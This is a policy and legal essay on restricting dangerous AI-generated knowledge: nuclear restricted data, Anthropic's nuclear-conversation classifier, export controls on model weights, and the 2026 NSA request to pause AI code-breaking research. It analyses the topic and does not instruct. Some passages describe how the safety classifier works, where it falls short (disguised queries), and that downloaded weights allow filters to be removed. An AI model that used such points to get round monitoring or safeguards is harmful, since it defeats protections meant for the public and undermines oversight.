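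The horsepox project is the best counterexample. A small, experienced team made a virus using mail-order DNA, and information and those orders were most of what it needed. DNA suppliers are therefore an important checkpoint, and the government is tightening the rules on buying from them. Harvard Medical School reports that, under guidance NIH issued in November 2026, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy, starting on 13 July 2027. The requirement does not apply to buyers who use private money.

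## AI models and restricted data, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write text of its own. It stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, and GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. OpenAI published a paper on its method and the weights of a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

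This was the AI field's first large dispute over publication, and the restraint did not last. OpenAI had withheld the model but published a description of it, and in August two graduate students at Brown University used that description and about $50,000 worth of computing to build and post their own copy.

In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of Oxford University argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers should not simply copy the way software flaws are disclosed, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which nobody can patch. People who find a software flaw usually tell the maker, wait for a repair and then publish. This works because the maker can send a patch to every user. But a paper on faking voices helps a fraudster at once, while banks and families may take years to adapt. Whether publication helps attackers more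 than defenders also depends on whether the attackers would have found the method anyway and whether they have the skill to use it.

By 2026 the leading American developers kept their weights private and sold access to models on their own servers (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*), but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were quickly becoming more popular. The government had also begun to examine models before release. Under an executive order of June 2026, agencies use classified tests to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. They then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first release to selected partners, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The National Security Agency's director helps set the standard and decides which models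 meet it. The programme is voluntary, but the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Can an answer be restricted data?

These tests concern hacking, for which no law resembles the Atomic Energy Act. The 1954 act may already apply when a model explains how a nuclear weapon works. Zhang and Henderson argue that an answer containing bomb instructions may well communicate restricted data, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. They rely on the government's 1979 theory that combining published facts can create a new secret.

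The statute supports them on the first point. It covers "all data concerning" weapon design, so under the born-secret reading an accurate description of a design is restricted data whether a physicist or a program wrote it.

The rest of the case for liability is weaker than Zhang and Henderson suggest when they put it at a "high chance." The theory of assembled facts rests on one trial judge's preliminary ruling. The Department of Energy's rules also require a signed decision to classify private information. The department is not known to have made one about an AI model, and the two officials who can sign could hardly review all the answers a popular model gives in a single day. They would instead have to classify a concept, then ask the developer to block every answer that reveals it.

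Language models also make mistakes, and can describe an unworkable device in the same confident terms as a workable one. The definition covers data "concerning" design and does not require the data to be true. But a design that would fail gives a foreign nation no advantage, so communicating it seems unlikely to meet the Act's test for a crime unless part of it was correct and useful.

### Can the model itself be restricted data?

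Zhang and Henderson also suggest that an open-weight model might be restricted data if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from its weights. The model, or perhaps only the weights that hold the secrets, would then be restricted data as soon as training encoded the secrets. If a developer can stop the model from revealing them, Zhang and Henderson think that only the outputs might be restricted data. A company can filter answers on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can remove any filter.

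Weights are plainly data in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear that they are data "concerning" atomic weapons. A single weight means nothing by itself, and researchers usually cannot point to the ones that hold a particular fact. The offences are easier for a prosecutor to use than the definition here, because they cover information "involving or incorporating" restricted data. The government could therefore argue that a file of weights incorporates a secret without claiming that the whole file is one. (The same clause lists a "model" among the things that can incorporate restricted data, but the drafters meant a physical one.)

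How the model produces its answer should matter. If it reproduces a design that was in its training text, it resembles a library that holds a secret document, and "incorporating" fits well. If it derives the design from ordinary physics, it resembles the student with textbooks. The student's calculation may be restricted data once it exists, but nobody would say that the student's education already was. A court that treated the ability to derive a secret as the secret itself would have trouble explaining why physics departments may still teach. However, it can be very hard to tell from outside whether a model has reproduced a design or derived it.

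Zhang and Henderson's distinction between filtered and unfiltered models makes more sense as a distinction about communicating restricted data than about what counts as restricted data, since information stays restricted even when a filter blocks access to it. A developer who keeps the weights private and blocks answers containing the data has disclosed nothing, and none of the Act's main offences covers possession alone.

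### Who communicates?

The Act's definition of a person includes companies but not software, so a model cannot break the law. When a model on a company's servers answers a user's question, the company is the most likely defendant, because it controls the system that sends the answer. The company could argue that no employee knew the answer existed. A user who receives the answer commits an offence only if they acquire it with intent to injure the United States or help another nation, though posting it online may count as communicating it.

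The developer of an open-weight model only publishes the file. Anyone who later runs it gets the answer from their own computer, and the developer neither sends that answer nor learns of it. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the weights incorporated restricted data when they were released. The legal case is weakest for a model that can work out a design but has not memorised one, even though its release is just as irreversible.

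### What would a developer have reason to believe?

To convict an outsider, prosecutors must prove that the person had at least "reason to believe" the data would be used against the United States or for a foreign nation's benefit. Zhang and Henderson think that AI developers may have supplied this evidence in their own statements. In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the field was "substantially closer" to real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson also note that Judge Warren, in the *Progressive* case, seemed to assume the publisher had the required state of mind once the government had shown that the information was potentially harmful.

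A general warning about future models is weak evidence, though. The statute requires reason to believe that someone will use "such data", which means the particular data disclosed. A company that says AI may one day help build weapons has not said that the model it is releasing contains a usable design. If courts treated such warnings as admissions, company lawyers would advise against publishing them, and the public would know less about the danger. Since *Counterman v. Colorado*, a court might also require proof that the developer consciously disregarded the risk.

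Test results would be far more damaging evidence. A developer would find it hard to plead ignorance after releasing the weights if its own experts had reported that the model gave a workable design, or if officials had warned it. This gives a cautious developer an unfortunate reason not to test, although a jury might see deliberate ignorance as disregard of the risk.

Zhang and Henderson compare advanced models to John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student who wrote a paper on bomb design. They expected the legal risk to grow as models approached the abilities of an undergraduate physicist. The leading models of 2026 are well past that level, so the risk is already present.

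### Federal law and state rules

The Act might also limit how states can regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have held developers of large models liable for critical harms, including mass deaths from nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone make. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson warn that federal law might have displaced the bill's nuclear provisions anyway. Under the doctrine of field preemption, states cannot regulate a subject that Congress has reserved for the federal government. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act already governs nuclear information and has no savings clause, a provision preserving state authority.

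The preemption argument is strong against a state that tried to license nuclear information or decide what was secret, but weaker against state liability for damage. In 1959 Congress added a limited savings clause that preserves states' power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a jury could award punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company for plutonium contamination, even though federal law controlled nuclear safety. SB 1047 would have imposed somewhat similar liability for harm. In any case, preemption under the Act would not affect state rules on chemical and biological weapons.

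### The testing problem

A developer who wants to avoid releasing restricted data first has to find out whether a model can produce it, which is hard for people without a clearance. If an uncleared engineer asks a model how a certain component works and gets a detailed reply, the engineer cannot check it, because the correct answer is classified and people who know it are not allowed to comment.

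Testing a model for restricted data can also produce restricted data. Under the born-secret reading, a correct reply is restricted data as soon as the model writes it. It may then stay in an ordinary company log and go to colleagues by ordinary email. A tester who collected hundreds of replies and marked the best ones would compile a better guide than the model had given any single user. Using experts with security clearances does not solve the problem, because their questions and marks can also reveal secrets. They need to work on a classified system and can share only part of what they learn.

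In October 2024 President Biden directed the Department of Energy to develop rapid tests of AI models for nuclear risks, including classified tests that could use restricted data. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US warhead stockpile, had already been testing Claude 3 Sonnet for Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), that work began in April 2024, and Anthropic believed it was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

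Zhang and Henderson accept that such informal talks may work for a handful of large companies, but smaller developers need to know whom to approach and what result would block a release. They recommend that the government publish thresholds and a clear procedure, giving priority to open-weight models and to systems that can do scientific research on their own.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of testing, Anthropic and the nuclear agency began to build a safeguard, which they announced in August 2025, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported. It is a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes how they made it without sharing their secrets with each other. The agency listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list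 at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and they used it to build a classifier that could work during a conversation.

To avoid handing over its users' conversations for testing, Anthropic generated artificial ones from the agency's examples (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, without ever having to explain the physics behind a label. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

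In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. Its errors were all missed weapons queries, which were 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of the whole test, so weapons queries must have made up about 73% of the test. In a test of 300 conversations, that leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 27 would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 80 without a mistake.

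Conversations about weapons development are also much rarer in real traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects concern weapons development, and a classifier catches about 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 95 weapons conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to further review, but not if it leads to closing the user's account.

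Anthropic had a mild form of this problem when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. Many people were asking about nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately alarming, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for how often the classifier catches people who disguise what they want.

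Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise security theatre. She argued that the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to any claim that the classifier keeps the government's documents safe. It applies less to the danger shown by the Livermore laboratory's Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists produced a credible weapon design from open literature. A model trained on the same literature might also produce one, and under the born-secret reading that design would still be restricted data.

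The classifier might help the company in court, because a company that blocks suspicious conversations has less reason to believe that anyone will receive usable data. But when the classifier flags a conversation, the company also learns that a particular user may be seeking a weapon, and it would have to act on that knowledge.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could adopt it with the agency's help. The approach suits only companies that run their own models. The executive order of June 2026 deals with hacking, so its tests do not give open-weight developers a substitute.

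### Are weights and outputs speech?

If the government barred a company from releasing a model or an answer, the company would probably invoke the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not decided whether either is speech. In a 2025 lawsuit over a large language model (LLM) chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls that conclusion contrary to both law and logic.

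Salib (2024) defends a similar conclusion. A chatbot can produce ideas that neither its maker nor its user has thought of or endorsed. Salib argues that its answer is neither the user's speech nor the maker's, just as a person's reply is not the speech of whoever asked the question and a child's words are not the parents' speech. He would still give outputs some protection, because rules on AI can burden human speech indirectly.

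Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect outputs more than that, as human speech amplified by a tool. They also cite decisions that protect listeners, such as Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda even though its foreign authors may have no constitutional rights. The listener's interest is the better ground for protection when someone asks a model a question, because the user wants to read the answer but did not write it. That interest would not settle a nuclear case, because a court that upheld an order against a human author's bomb design would also uphold one against a machine's.

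Opinion on weights is also divided. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, though they would protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* treats AI systems as tools for expression, which receive weaker protection than speech. Another Lawfare essay disagrees, arguing that language models are made from expression and also model it, so they have a strong claim to count as "pure speech".

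The instruction theory is persuasive for an ordinary safety rule, which applies to what a model can do, but it is harder for the government to use in a restricted data case. Its lawyers would have to argue that the weights contain information about weapons that people can get by asking, so that the Atomic Energy Act applies, and also that the weights convey nothing to people, so that the First Amendment does not. Both can be true, because a file may contain information that its maker never meant to express. But a judge would notice that the government wanted to suppress the file for its content, and might apply the strict test for content-based laws.

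Mark and Scher think an order forbidding researchers to publish would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licence for releasing models would be easier to defend if the licensing agency had clear standards, decided promptly and bore the burden of justifying a refusal, and if courts could review its decisions. Vagle recommends including these protections in any licensing of model weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

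### Export controls on weights

The government has tried to control model weights through export law instead. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the new control list entry, 4E091, as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many foreign destinations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, so a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing a model's weights.

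Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO. That month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that officials were told not to enforce it. BIS formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also added limits on chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

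#### The June 2026 directive

Between the announcement and the repeal, the Commerce Department imposed a much stricter control. In a letter on 12 June 2026, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

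Export law lets the department privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about workarounds for the models' safeguards, but the company considered these workarounds minor and common to other models.

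The legal basis was doubtful. An export within the United States requires the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of a hosted model never see its weights or source code. The department might argue that access is still a release because users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That argument is weakened by the department's own rules, which do not count sharing the machine-readable form of ordinary software with foreigners in the country as a release, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

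One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. The department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), which made an early ruling on the directive unlikely.

As of December 2026, the control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. Giving weights to a foreigner probably counts as a release of technology, so the department could still require a licence, either by letter or through a rule about a particular destination or use. Export law exempts software that a company has already made widely available. Khawam argues that controls can work only at the right points, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

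### Should Congress create a category for dangerous AI knowledge?

Mark and Scher discuss a statute, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let agencies classify AI research, including private research. They use the policy as an example and do not recommend it above others. They compare AI chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear physics. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also cites the Atomic Energy Act, along with the Invention Secrecy Act.

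The best argument for a new category is that existing law would let a private laboratory publish a method it discovered for making AI systems much more dangerous, and no one could recall the paper afterward. Congress could set the limits itself, as it did in 1946, and require officials to release harmless results. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a catastrophe before legislating, as governments have often done, may leave no chance to recover from one.

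They also suggest that secrecy has helped keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. Secrecy may have played a part, but so has the difficulty of obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium, and the nuclear record does not show how much each contributed.

One objection to a similar law for AI research is that the restricted category would be hard to define. In 1946 Congress could name weapons, fissionable material and energy. A training method that makes a model better at planning an attack will usually also help it plan a factory, so a category that covered such methods would cover much of the field. The government also had a monopoly in the atomic field in 1946, whereas companies and universities in many countries now do AI research, and an American statute would leave foreign laboratories free to publish.

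Secrecy would also keep results from people who look for faults in AI systems or build defences. The control over materials that makes nuclear secrecy useful is weaker for AI. Mark and Scher concede that AI has lower computational and physical barriers than nuclear weapons, and that more efficient methods may let people train capable models without huge data centres.

Slow rulemaking is another difficulty. Mark and Scher say the usual reviews and public comment for an important federal rule can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting, and they urge Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process. A born-secret category would impose secrecy immediately, since it would need no decision, but it would delay release instead. Researchers would then wait for permission to publish results that had become obsolete.

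The constitutional obstacle is also serious. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown AI causing destruction comparable to the atomic bomb's, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint based on speculative risk. Better evidence of a specific danger could justify restraining a specific paper, but it would not justify making a whole field secret in advance.

A narrower statute could restrict the dangerous content itself, such as a workable weapon design or the small share of pathogen data that some biologists want to control, whether a person or a model produced it. Such a statute would be easier to define and to defend in court than a ban on AI methods, but it would not stop a model from deriving the same content again for another user. Zhang and Henderson end with a similar doubt, writing that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governance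 should perhaps focus on what happens after someone has the information.

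## AI-found weaknesses in encryption and the request to stop research, 2026

In 2026 unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and have not published the details. If the discoveries had concerned nuclear weapons, they would immediately have been restricted data under the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act. The Act does not cover cryptography, so the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked the companies to stop such research temporarily.

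### The discoveries and the pauses

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing models before release. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said they had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

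Most of the earlier chronology rests on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with the joint statement, because a weakness can make a code easier to break while leaving it impractical to break today.

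*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes how news of the pauses came out in stages. The Information reported at the end of November that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. On 6 December Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the agency's request, and that Google's research had come almost to a standstill in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). One of the two said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October.

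Several outlets reported the same thing, though they may have spoken to the same people. The joint statement announces restrictions on access to the findings but does not mention a pause. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied. According to a *Financial Times* report, the NSA also asked the companies to confine further work to small teams cooperating with it, which would narrow the research more than halt it. Some later accounts use stronger words. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026), for instance, describes a directive, but Reuters described a request, and no order has become public.

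### Anthropic's published lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had first shown the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice.

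The official warnings followed two days later. The joint statement says they are unrelated to these papers, though many people assumed otherwise. Officials want everyone to move to the post-quantum standards because the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect those standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) also separates the warnings from the papers, and reports that outside cryptographers found the lattice papers interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

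If Anthropic really had been on hold since October, the pause did not stop it from publishing in November. It may have finished the lattice work earlier, or the pause may have covered only attacks on systems now in use.

### The warnings of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices, the NSA said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices did not consider this "an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies endorsed the faster move the same day. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai,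 2026) quotes a news report in which British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

None of the official statements named the affected systems. In a short notice on 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but it named no algorithms.

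Outsiders began to work out which encryption methods were affected anyway. The NSA had told operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for its most sensitive systems. It did not say that anyone had broken them, but cryptographers treated the list as a clue. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of older public-key encryption, were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. On 7 December the *New York Times* named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.

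In 1942 Flerov could infer an American bomb project from missing papers. The warnings of 2026 gave outsiders more information than that, and the government could hardly have avoided it. Officials can keep a warhead design secret without asking the public to do anything, but the owners of a weak encryption system have to replace it, and they need some idea of what to replace first. Vague warnings can also do harm. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement, and Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline.

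### The rules under discussion

According to the two Reuters sources, the NSA is weighing three restrictions and has shared its proposals with the companies. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking. Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

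The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions, but it responded publicly on 8 December. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency disputed the accounts of a requested pause. According to Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the agency said it was working with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied wanting to slow technological progress. That denial does not rule out a request to pause one line of research, which an agency could regard as a way to protect that research.

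Company policy already limits what customers may do. By 8 December Anthropic had forbidden its customers to use Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security relies. The ban applies even to customers in Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work. Anthropic expects its new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admits that they may block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and some number theory.

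The percentage is low mainly because few people use Claude for cryptography, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards will block a cryptographer. The biologists' tiered-access schemes would at least give approved researchers access. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested on 8 December that the government might go further and reserve some dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories.

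### What could support a binding order?

The NSA sets security requirements for national security systems, but that role does not give it authority over what a private company's mathematicians may study. Democracy Now! calls the NSA's legal authority to impose the restrictions unclear. Several other government powers might support part of what the agency reportedly wants, though each falls short in some way.

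Under Executive Order 13526, officials could classify their own analysis of a company's report but not the company's independent discovery, at least while the company kept control of it.

The proposed clearances could change that by making the secrecy legally binding, although it would still have begun with the companies' consent. Cleared staff sign nondisclosure agreements, which courts will enforce, as they did against Victor Marchetti in 1972. If companies did their code-breaking research under a government contract, with cleared staff, officials could classify the results in the ordinary way. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own work.

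The statute on publishing classified information about codes, which Justice White cited in 1971, may apply more broadly. It defines classified information as anything that an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution, and does not expressly require the government to own the information. The NSA could try designating a company's finding about a code that the government uses. A court might well reject such a broad reading, which would come close to a born-secret rule for cryptography. The statute punishes disclosure, so it could not support an order to stop research.

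The government most recently used its power under export law in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models. Until then, according to Tom's Hardware, the government had applied such controls only to the hardware that AI runs on. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* reports that the letter covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. A similar letter could forbid a company to share a cryptographic finding with foreign staff, but American staff could continue working on it. A ban on publishing the finding would face the same constitutional objections that courts raised to the encryption controls of the 1990s. The government could use the Invention Secrecy Act only if the company applied for a patent.

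A compulsory first look might be the easiest of the three rules to impose. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require AI developers to report safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, so its legality was never settled. Requiring a company to tell the government something still raises fewer First Amendment problems than forbidding it to tell anyone else.

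### How voluntary is the restraint?

The companies have their own reasons to cooperate. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and they are moving most of their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They would also take much of the blame if a criminal used one of their models to break into a bank.

But they also have reasons to fear refusing. After the June letter, Anthropic knew how quickly the government could force it to withdraw a model. The NSA helps decide which new models the government tests before release, and it uses Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. VandeHei reports, again without naming a source, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission could stop private centrifuge research by asking, because the companies needed its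 permits. AI companies are in a similar position, although no law requires a permit to train a model.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A cryptographer whose questions Claude now refuses might argue that the NSA coerced Anthropic, but would have to prove that Anthropic acted because of government pressure and not on its own judgment. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), plaintiffs who blamed officials for social media companies' moderation lost because they could not show that connection. The connection would be harder still to show when the officials and the companies discuss the subject in secret.

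### Compared with restricted data

| | Restricted data | AI research on code-breaking, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress defined the category; the Department of Energy decides what to release | The companies, in consultation with the government |
| Private discoveries | Secret from creation, on the born-secret reading | Secret only if the discoverer agrees |
| Review | A signed decision and public notice before officials classify private information; a judge must approve any injunction | No published criteria or right of appeal |
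| Consequence of refusing | Possible injunction, fine or prison | No known legal penalty, but possible loss of official goodwill |
| How secrecy ends | Declassification, when publication poses no undue risk | No announced date or condition |

The informal arrangement restricts outsiders much less than the Atomic Energy Acts do. A university team that found the same weaknesses with its own methods would be free to publish them, whereas a physicist who published an equivalent result about warheads would risk prosecution. The NSA's reported proposals would narrow that difference only for people who work for AI companies or rely on their models.

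Despite its faults, the statute allows more review than the 2026 request. Its definition of restricted data is public, and an author who refuses to comply can make the government explain itself to a judge. Even the NSA's voluntary review of 1981 let authors appeal to a committee. In 2026 nobody outside the talks can tell which research the companies have stopped, what standard officials applied or whether they asked for too much. The companies could challenge a request by refusing it, but researchers elsewhere who would have benefited from the work have no way to challenge it.

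Secrecy about an encryption weakness could end once people stop using the system, because the weakness would then matter much less. That may take a long time. An executive order President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to new encryption and until 2035 to finish. Even then, publication would carry some risk, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. If officials waited until no old message was worth reading, the secret might last as long as restricted data often does.

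### Who should decide, and whether to keep looking

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government was right to take charge of research into code-breaking. In a podcast released on 6 December, he called it a huge national security issue and said the government should decide how the research is done and who sees the results. He presented encryption as something of a special case because the state has such a strong interest in it. Elected governments are more accountable than AI companies, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to Altman, but less clearly a reason to leave it to an intelligence agency acting in private.

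According to VandeHei, officials also worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies are largely responsible for their own security, and a pause means there will be no new results to steal. It does not protect the results they already have, which need the tighter security that the companies say they have introduced. It also keeps defenders from learning about the next weakness.

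The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued in *Fortune* for disclosing such discoveries carefully without slowing the research, since nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her in their joint statement, which suggests that they may have some reservations about the pause. Soghoian made the same point to Reuters, saying "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicting that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

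The discoveries support this argument, because two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and apply to cryptography, a two-month pause gives up about two-thirds of the American lead. The estimates concern general ability, though, and a foreign laboratory would also have to choose to use its computing power on this problem.

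Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding flaws would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 plan for encryption to which the government would hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually gave it up. Outside scrutiny helped in that case, but few people depended on the Clipper Chip. A published attack on encryption in daily use could do harm before anyone replaced it. Castro also supports responsible disclosure, so he does not object to the companies reporting flaws privately first, only to restrictions on looking for them.

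Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is more worried about universities. He says models now refuse to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Engineers who must choose and test replacements for weak systems need the same tools. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions and small ones to go without. He fears that the NSA could in this way gain the control over academic cryptography that it failed to get in the 1970s. His longer-term prediction that young researchers will avoid the United States is guesswork, but Anthropic's own description of what its safeguards may block supports his complaint about current refusals.

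The proposed first look poses a problem because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could warn the public or quietly exploit it. Castro points out that the NSA once influenced a NIST standard to weaken it, and Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses that the AI models found. The agency's public warning in December, which came sooner than the companies expected, counts somewhat in its favour, and Soghoian concedes that it has been the most useful official source of technical information.

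He would still prefer NIST to speak for the government, and he wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. As he understands it, those who know the details had to promise secrecy and would lose access to further information if they talked. The editors of *The Progressive* had a similar problem in 1979, when their lawyers could read the government's secret evidence but could not discuss it with them.
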